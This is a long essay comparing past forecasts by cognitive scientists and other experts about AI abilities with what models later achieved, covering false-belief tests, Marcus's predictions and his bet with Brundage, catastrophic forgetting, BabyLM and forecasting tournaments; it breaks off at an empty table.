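Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with stories in which somebody misses an important event. Kosinski claimed early on that GPT-3 could understand them, but the model failed when Ullman made small changes to the stories. In 2024 Kosinski published a stricter test with 40 tasks, each with eight variants, including some in which the character knew the truth. A model had to get all eight right to pass a task. Models from before 2022 passed none, later versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT passed 20 percent, and GPT-4 passed 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds.

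In the same year, a team led by James Strachan compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat them at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did worse at spotting tactless remarks. Follow-up questions suggested that the model often inferred what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit to an answer.

A harder version of the false-belief test asks what the character will do. In a study by Yuling Gu and colleagues, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that she wouldn't know about the mould, but it predicted her behaviour correctly only about half the time. A later model that wrote out its reasoning did much better. By 2026 the simple false-belief story was too easy, and too common in published text, to be a good test, but it is still useful to test whether a model uses what it has inferred.

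### Causes and physical objects

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2017) included intuitive physics, intuitive psychology, causal models, compositionality and learning to learn in its list of ingredients missing from AI. Babies show intuitive physics, for example, when they expect objects to persist and not to pass through one another. The paper recommended that AI researchers supply these ingredients and left open whether networks might acquire them by learning, so it was more a research proposal than a forecast of failure.

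PIQA, a written test of physical common sense, includes a question about how to separate an egg yolk with a water bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, and the other option is to keep pushing. In 2019 people scored 95 percent on the test and the best model scored 77. GPT-3 reached 83 percent a year later, and the test is now too easy to be much use for comparing leading models. Models have had more trouble with video. In June 2025 Meta's researchers showed models pairs of videos, one of a possible event and one of an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Most of the models did no better than guessing, while people were almost perfect.

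Causal questions show the same split between knowledge and observation. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two things causes the other, such as altitude and temperature. It was right 97 percent of the time, much more often than programs that analysed the measurements. But GPT-4 used the names of the variables and had apparently memorised part of the test, so its answers are much less useful to a scientist studying two new variables than to someone asking about familiar ones.

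### Bodies

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" in 2023, in which an artificial animal would have to cope with the physical world as well as the real animal does. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump between trees. The researchers argued that such skills took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and language took very little time, so the AI field had started with the easier problem.

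No machine has passed this test, and nobody has published a series of scores. The nearest evidence comes from robots at work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a person. The claim that machines lack physical skill has held up better than any other item on the lists, but some critics took it further. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Today's models are an imperfect test of that claim, because most of them also train on images and on tasks with checkable answers. Still, they became good at programming and mathematics without first learning the physical skills of a squirrel.

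### Whether passing shows the ability

Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the case for doubt with BERT, a Google language model that scored nearly as well as people on a test of arguments. One question argued that felons should be allowed to vote, since someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life. The model had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Other researchers noticed that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance. Larger models can pick up subtler clues, so a test that is valid for people may not be valid for them.

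Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations spurious if they let a model do everything a person's concepts would. They suggest that this might be another kind of understanding, suited to problems with a great deal of recorded knowledge, while human understanding suits problems with little data and clear causes. In 2022, 480 specialists in language processing were almost evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could one day understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51 percent agreeing that it could.

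### Marcus's prompts

Marcus has made more checkable claims about language models than any other cognitive scientist. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 sentences to complete. In its completions, two trophies plus one more made five, and somebody from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. He concluded that learning from text without built-in knowledge had failed so far and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. That August he and Davis published similar failures by GPT-3. For example, GPT-3 added "You are now dead" to a story in which a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice mixed with a teaspoon of grape juice.

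Scott Alexander tried Marcus's prompts on an improved GPT-3 in 2022 and reported the results in *My Bet*. The model solved between five and seven of the nine that had defeated GPT-2, depending on how strictly he marked, and 4.5 of the six that had defeated the original GPT-3. It got the half point on a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers, where it still sent him to court in a bathing suit but added that this would normally be inappropriate. Alexander also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. On the strict count, the model got 63 percent of the 15 original prompts right, and a five-year-old got 73 percent.

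Some of the remaining failures came from the wording of the prompts. When asked to continue a story about keys left in a pub, the model put the keys in the narrator's purse. It answered correctly when Alexander asked directly where the keys were.

Marcus replied that the underlying weakness remained, and offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of new failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same. Both forecasts came true. Particular failures disappeared within a year or two, and people kept finding others. Alexander's simple extrapolation was a more useful guide to the next model's abilities than a theory of what the models lacked.

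### Marcus's forecasts

In December 2022, about three months before GPT-4 came out, Marcus made seven predictions about it. He expected it to make foolish errors, reason unreliably and often state falsehoods. He also predicted that its output would be too unreliable to connect to other programs, that it would not be a general intelligence, and that getting it to do what people want would remain an unsolved problem. Finally, he predicted that language models would be only one part of an eventual general intelligence. He conceded that GPT-4 would solve many individual items from older tests but expected it to still fail on longer, more complicated cases, which accurately described what happened. His prediction about other programs was the least accurate, since later models operate software for days at a time.

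Two years later, Marcus judged that the predictions had largely held for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending. He also called his seven forecasts for 2024 itself "pretty much right on the money". A critic who marked the 2024 forecasts at his request gave him 3.25 out of seven, which Marcus called uncharitable. They agreed about false statements and price wars, but disagreed most about whether 2024 had brought a "massive advance". Marcus had named GPT-5 as the yardstick, and OpenAI had not released it. The critic thought that the company's first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, were a massive advance even though they weren't called GPT-5.

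Marcus published 25 forecasts for 2025, 17 of them with high confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of those 17 as correct. At least six were about topics like profits, regulation and lawsuits, so they are weak evidence about his understanding of minds. Others were almost certain to come true, such as the forecast that reasoning errors would "continue to haunt" AI. One of the most specific was that no single system would solve more than four of ten tasks he had set. Jessica Taylor, who scores AI forecasts every year, marks it correct in *2025 in AI predictions*.

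Taylor's review also shows why he scored well. Most of the forecasts she checked for 2025 expected too much progress, including Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. But a forecast can miss its deadline and still be right about the direction of progress. One that she marked false gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of 2025. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

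Marcus was less careful when he claimed vindication. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, he cited a new Arizona State University study in *GPT-5* (Marcus, 2025) as proof that even the latest models could not generalise beyond their training. The researchers had trained small models from scratch, so their results were at best indirect evidence about large ones. Marcus admitted that his most mistaken forecast was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

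Marcus predicted that general intelligence would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". Brooks's assessment supports the forecast about robots. The forecast about general intelligence depends on how the term is defined and still has a year to run. Marcus also expected to be less accurate than in 2025, because researchers had begun to try a wider range of ideas.

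### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case. Marcus deserves credit for repeatedly forecasting that hallucinations would persist. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guessed instead of declining when they could not answer a question correctly.

| Model | Share of such questions on which it guessed |
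|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These percentages apply only to the questions a model does not know the answer to. If a model knew 60 answers out of 100 and guessed on 59 percent of the other 40, it would give about 24 false answers. If it guessed on 4 percent of them, it would give one or two.

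The problem has therefore persisted through several generations of models, as Marcus said it would. But the spread between 4 and 59 percent counts against his explanation that the models lack something essential. All four are large language models, so much seems to depend on how developers train them to handle uncertainty.

### The bet with Brundage

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At these odds Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is:

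20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91 percent

Marcus and Brundage each promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the bet puts less at risk than it seems to. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

The tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations
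- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. A panel of judges will decide, and may allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the result would not depend on robot hardware. They consider four tasks within reach of ordinary adults, two expert work and four the limit of human ability. Brundage therefore needs AI to complete at least two of the hardest four to win.

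In September 2026, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". At the end of 2025, Taylor had thought AI could perhaps manage the reading task. Marcus's count also looks too low for the proofs, given what models did in mathematics two months later, but the agreed test is 20 successes on 20 papers from different fields, and the bet remains open.

### Reasoning and the proofs of 2026

Most of the lists included reasoning. Marcus wrote in 2020 that it had not been solved. In 2022, Mitchell and Krakauer included reasoning about combinations and counterfactuals among the abilities AI lacked, apart from "limited sparks" in the largest models.

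Before November 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was no closer to being solved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted every step.

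Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI could have done it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and the proof relied on Lean and on a two-million-line library of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which relied on brute force and did not generalise. He gave the proof's length as 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge later called a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length as 60,000 pages.

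Marcus is right about this proof, but other results don't fit his account. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, researchers confirmed it, and the paper is five pages long. Such a short proof is hard to describe as brute force. Claude also writes software and essays, which Deep Blue could not do.

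In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must give people insight. Mathematicians may reasonably want that, but a machine could reason its way to a proof without teaching them anything. The claim that language models cannot reason is false in mathematics, unless "reasoning" means reasoning as people do. Marcus's narrower 2024 forecast, that methods relying on checking answers would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, has been right so far.

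### Hofstadter's change of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter forecast in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue refuted this in 1997. In June 2022, he wrote in The Economist that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It answered October 2016, and he concluded that it had no idea what it was saying.

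A year later he told the interviewer Amy Jo Kim that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that machines as capable as people might be hundreds of years away. Then machines reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, from chess and Go to translation and sensible answers to difficult questions. He now suspected that the human mind was less complex than he had imagined, and the prospect of machines overtaking people terrified him.

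He also gave a technical reason for his surprise. His account of the mind depended on loops, in which a system perceives and acts on itself, but signals pass through a language model's network in only one direction. He would never have expected deep thinking to come from that. The bridging assumption was that thought needs loops inside the network. But a model writing a passage takes each word it has produced back in as input for the next, so the overall process has a loop even though a single pass does not.

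## Weaknesses and remedies that the study of minds foresaw

Language models acquired many of the abilities on the sceptics' lists within a few years. Some other weaknesses that psychologists noticed have lasted for decades, and the study of minds also suggested remedies for a few of them.

### New sums that erased old ones

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), the network first trained on the 17 sums that add one (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9) until it got them all right. It then trained on the 17 sums that add two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100 percent to 20 percent. By the tenth round it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth it was zero.

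People forget more slowly than this. In a 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood, volunteers memorised pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learned new partners for the same nonsense syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, and it again forgot almost at once. Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in networks, but some had described the effect as mild or easy to avoid. The comparison with people showed how severe the effect was.

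The cause is that a single set of weights stores everything. Take an invented network with two inputs and two weights:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the network first learns to answer 4 when both inputs are 1, and training sets each weight to 2. It then learns to answer 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 2. When both inputs are 1, the network now answers 2 instead of 4. Weights of 0 and 4 would give the right answer in both cases, and training would reach them if it alternated between the two examples.

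McCloskey and Cohen suggested that this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, might be a fundamental limit on networks of this kind. French reports early evidence that it was not fundamental. Networks sometimes relearned "forgotten" material very quickly, so some trace of it must have survived. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington found that in highly structured subjects the problem disappeared if the network had first trained on a random sample of the subject. Language models train on an enormous sample of text before they learn anything more specific. In 2022 Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found that large networks prepared in this way forget less than networks that start from random parameters.

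### A fast memory and a slow one

In 1995 James McClelland, who had helped build the past-tense network, proposed with Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by having two memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, records single events quickly and keeps them separate. The cortex changes its connections slowly and picks up what many events have in common. The hippocampus replays its memories to the cortex, partly during sleep, so the cortex learns new events mixed in with old ones. The theory, called complementary learning systems, explains why damage to the hippocampus tends to destroy recent memories and spare much older ones.

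However, new learning may sometimes erase old learning in brains too. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They made the second switch no faster than the first, as if learning the 8-second wait had erased what they knew about the 40-second one. Rats that had learned both waits together could switch between them quickly.

Developers now mostly avoid the problem by keeping a model's parameters fixed after release. Tablan (2026) points out in *Learning on the Job* that an agent that works out how to handle a difficult request today must therefore work it out again when the same request comes back tomorrow. His remedy is an external memory. After each task, the system turns the result or a user's correction into written rules, which the agent can look up later. The success rates of Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 rose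 over repeated trials with this memory and stayed flat without it.

Such an agent resembles half of the 1995 theory. Its written rules act as a fast memory and its parameters as a slow one. In the brain, memories pass from the hippocampus to the cortex, but nothing passes from the agent's rules into its parameters. In 2026, agents therefore learn after deployment through a form of note-taking, and routinely updating a released model's parameters remains an unsolved problem.

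Part of the difficulty is unrelated to memory, and a psychologist would have had little reason to foresee it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, because the safety reviews, test results and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of parameters. It proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file, though one of the eight steps in its argument is still unresolved.

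Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind an algorithm he helped develop. He has a stake in being right, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

### Words heard and words read

Psychologists who study children also noticed how much more language models need. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, which comes to between 24 and 84 million by the age of 12. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, its developers trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens:

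32 trillion ÷ 84 million ≈ 380,000

32 trillion ÷ 24 million ≈ 1.3 million

The model's training data therefore contained roughly 400,000 to 1.3 million times as much language as a child hears in 12 years. It was also about a hundred times the size of GPT-3's in 2020, so the gap between models and children has grown.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. A token is often only part of a word, and much of the text consists of computer code, mathematics and facts that no 12-year-old knows. Children also see and touch the things people talk to them about. But these corrections can't account for most of such a large difference.

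Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, offers a possible explanation. He analysed parents' reports on the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age t as:

odds ∝ t^κ

If κ were 1, each new month of listening would add as much as the last, and a child 10 percent older would have 1.1 times the odds of saying the word. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6 the older child would have about 2.7 times the odds. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

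Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' values of κ were close to 1. Children may speed up because their brains mature, or because the words they know help them work out new ones. The study can't separate these explanations, and parents' reports partly reflect how talkative a child is becoming. Still, the difference it describes between children and models is more specific than a ratio of word counts.

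### Training on a child's share of language

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM contests to train the best model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. A common test, BLiMP, involves picking the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones. Individual people agree with the answer key nearly 90 percent of the time. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. It had learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones.

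*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that on 6 May 2026, during the fourth contest, the best scores were about 81 percent for English, 82 percent for Dutch and 79 percent for Chinese. The English score is lower than GPT-BERT's, but that isn't necessarily a step backwards, because GPT-BERT competed before the organisers limited how many passes a model could make over its training text. More passes had improved results, and even ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words of training text, more than any child gets.

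Small models still do badly on the rarer constructions at the centre of the debate about inborn grammar, such as question formation. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the contests have neither refuted nor confirmed the poverty of the stimulus argument. Wilcox et al. (2025) emphasise the more positive result that models can learn robust generalisations about language from about as much data as a human receives, though not yet by humanlike means.

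Many contestants borrowed ideas from child development, with disappointing results. The most popular idea, training on simple sentences before harder ones, mostly failed in the first contest. It was again the most common approach in the third, but the best entries instead changed the model's design or training task. The third contest also let models learn from a larger model's feedback, somewhat as a child learns from a parent, but *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores were generally higher with text alone. GPT-2 models trained on children's conversations did no better on BLiMP than those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.

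Research on children therefore helped identify a real and lasting inefficiency in language models, which need far more text than children do, but engineers have not yet learned from it how to remove the inefficiency. The comparison was also easy to misuse as a forecast of ability. Someone who inferred in 2019 that models would stay poor at English because they needed too much text would have been wrong, since developers could supply more. The inefficiency matters most where developers cannot get more data, as with rare languages or robots' movements.

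### Easy for a one-year-old

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that this was because evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years refining perception and movement, while abstract thought is so recent that people are not yet very good at it. Applying this explanation to AI assumes that whatever took evolution a long time will also be hard for engineers.

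The observation was very useful in 1988, when many people still took a program's skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. It has held up well for movement. Humanoid robots have low productivity, and no machine can do all of a cleaner's work in an unfamiliar house, even though machines can now prove famous conjectures.

Moravec's claim has held up less well for perception. By 2015 networks made slightly fewer errors than a trained person on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Sorting photographs is only a small part of seeing, and later models still had trouble recognising physically impossible events in videos. But networks became good at recognising objects several years before they could write a coherent page, which doesn't fit Moravec's explanation, because vision evolved long before language.

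The supply of examples explains the order better than evolutionary age does. The internet contained millions of labelled photographs and then trillions of words, but no comparable record of the forces in a person's hand as they fold a shirt. Robots also have to cope with conditions missing from their training. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has practised for millions of steps and then meets an object that is lighter than expected. The doctoral student Ying Wang and her colleagues, including Yann LeCun, developed a method that lets a robot adjust its model of the world to such surprises while planning. If data is the main obstacle, robots could improve quickly once companies collect enough of it. Evolutionary age gives no reason to expect this.

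### Getting the words right and using them to think

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of language skill. Formal competence is getting the form right. English speakers know, for example, that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

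Their evidence comes from brain scans and from people who have lost language. In the scans, a network of areas, usually in the left half of the brain, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, understand a computer program or think about somebody else's beliefs. Some people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language usually caused by a stroke, have almost no words left but can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect.

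Mahowald and colleagues argued that training a model to predict words would give it formal competence, but not necessarily functional competence. They first released the paper in January 2023, when models were already fluent but unreliable, so their argument partly described what they could already see. They forecast that functional competence might require separate mechanisms, either built by engineers or developed by the network in training.

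The general pattern has held. In the third BabyLM contest, some small models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on grammar but did worse than both it and people on a set of tasks that require understanding. Larger models improved most at reasoning when developers added training beyond text prediction. In January 2025 the company DeepSeek further trained a model that had learned to predict text, mainly by rewarding correct answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent.

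In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson. He points out that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. He thinks this is because language leaves out so much detail and records mostly what matters, which makes it far easier to predict what happens next. Half a minute of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3.

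These positions are more compatible than they look. The aphasia patients had used language for decades before losing it, so they show that an adult can reason without language, but not that anyone could learn to reason as well without it. And a model could learn a great deal about reasoning from text yet still need further training to apply it reliably. The brain evidence is a weaker guide to machine design, because reasoning models do much of their reasoning in written language, whereas the brain's language areas are largely inactive during logic and arithmetic. For this reason, Rothschild counts these models as support for his view.

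### Replay and slow thought

In July 2017 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind who had trained as a neuroscientist, published *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* with three colleagues. They argued that studying the brain had already given AI several of its best ideas and could help with what was still missing, including efficient learning, an understanding of physical objects, and the ability to imagine and plan. They did not insist that machines copy the brain.

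Replay was one of their main examples. DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, and its inventors compared this with the hippocampus. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin used replay to train simulated robots in 1992, three years before the theory of complementary learning systems, because he wanted to get more use out of each experience. The theory later gave a good account of why replay works, and may have encouraged DeepMind to use it.

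The brain has a better claim to a method that DeepMind published in 2017 for learning several tasks in turn. Neuroscientists had found that some synapses become harder to change after learning. The method does something similar by adding a penalty during training on a new task:

penalty = sum of importance × (new weight − old weight)²

The method assigns high importance to weights that mattered a great deal for an earlier task, so later training changes them little. This reduced forgetting across a series of Atari games, but it has not become the standard way to keep language models up to date. Developers who continue a model's training more often mix old text with the new, which in McCloskey and Cohen's problem would mean mixing the two sets of sums.

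The idea of slow thought has a similar history. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In December 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, gave a talk called *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* at the NeurIPS conference. He said that networks were good at fast thinking and needed to acquire the slow kind. He expected this to come from extending deep learning rather than attaching it to a traditional symbolic program.

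This was a good forecast of direction. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and much of the progress in mathematics and programming since then has come from such models. They are neural networks that learned to spend longer on hard problems, broadly as Bengio had hoped. However, most of his talk was about how to build such networks, and he proposed ones that represent a few high-level variables at a time and learn causes in separable pieces. The reasoning models were instead ordinary transformers that wrote out long chains of steps and received rewards for correct answers.

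Other researchers had applied the distinction more directly. In 2017 Thomas Anthony and colleagues described a program for the board game Hex in which a slow search found good moves and a fast network learned to imitate them. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, has recalled that his poker program acted almost instantly when it lost to professionals in 2015, while the professionals stopped to think about difficult hands. He later found that letting a program compute for about 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger. Watching people suggested the remedy to him, though anyone watching the game could have noticed the same thing. Chess programmers had used slow search since the 1950s without needing a theory of two systems.

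### How long the gaps lasted

These researchers were right about what would be hard for machines, but they rarely said for how long. The gaps they identified have lasted for very different periods. Networks matched a trained person at sorting photographs 27 years after Moravec's observation, and reasoning models arrived less than five years after Bengio's talk. Catastrophic forgetting is still a problem 37 years after McCloskey and Cohen's experiment.

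That order depended on when labelled photographs and fast graphics chips became available, and on how easily a program could check an answer in mathematics. A forecaster could not have predicted it from the psychology. Even Moravec, in the same book as his remark about one-year-olds, based his forecast of human-level AI by 2010 on the speed of computers.

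## What comparisons between groups of forecasters show

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the cold war often disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next, which made it unclear what "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Experts on the mind pose the same problem, as the dispute between Pinker and Rumelhart showed. To find out whether their knowledge helps, somebody would have to ask many cognitive scientists, linguists, neuroscientists, AI researchers and skilled generalists the same questions about AI and compare the groups' scores.

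Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI capability forecasts by people with and without expertise in cognitive science or neuroscience. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, by Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, is a similar study in a neighbouring field, but it isn't about AI. Studies of AI forecasting compare other groups.

### Specialists against superforecasters

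In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, the same one that Hadshar compared with Cotra's inputs. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding scores in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows how likely each group had thought the actual outcome on four questions about AI, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

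| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

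Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own subject were almost equally accurate. One possible reason is that the experts expected fast progress in other technologies too. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The same optimism made the experts' AI forecasts more accurate, so their lead on AI may owe as much to optimism as to knowledge. The four AI questions are also not fully independent tests, because anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all of them.

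Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was also almost unrelated to their views about risks by 2100. A group's good record over three years would therefore be a poor reason to trust its forecasts for the rest of the century.

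The institute gives no separate score for cognitive scientists, linguists or neuroscientists.

### A panel with four kinds of expert

The institute began a larger project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The four groups of experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, and policy researchers. The organisers did not recruit cognitive scientists or neuroscientists as a group. They classify experts by current employer, so a neuroscientist at an AI company would presumably count as part of the industry.

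The four groups made very similar forecasts, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant, although individuals disagreed widely. For example, the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent and another quarter put it below 30 percent. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after the panel's report came out.

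These results leave open whether a forecaster's field matters much. They compare what the groups expected, and most of the questions have no answers yet, so the groups could still turn out to differ in accuracy. Also, unlike economists, some linguists hold a theory that implies a neural network can't learn grammar, so their forecasts might differ from a computer scientist's far more than an economist's would.

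In a survey in April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The survey used a stricter version of METR's measure, in which a model has to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast, and the other two also look too low, since more than seven months of the year remained.

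The experts and superforecasters have also moved closer together. In 2025 and 2026, panel members rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a scale where electricity is at level 8. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. Their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are close too. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Both groups gave a median 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects the agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

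The organisers decide in advance how they will settle each question, and they reward members for accuracy. They could get the missing comparison fairly simply by recruiting a fifth group, made up of people who study minds.

### What language researchers expected in 2022

Surveys by field are more common than scored forecasts. In May and June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed people who work on language technology. The published results cover 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey, those who had recently written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals. Respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. Four of the survey's statements were about scale and the study of language.

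| Statement | Agreed | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
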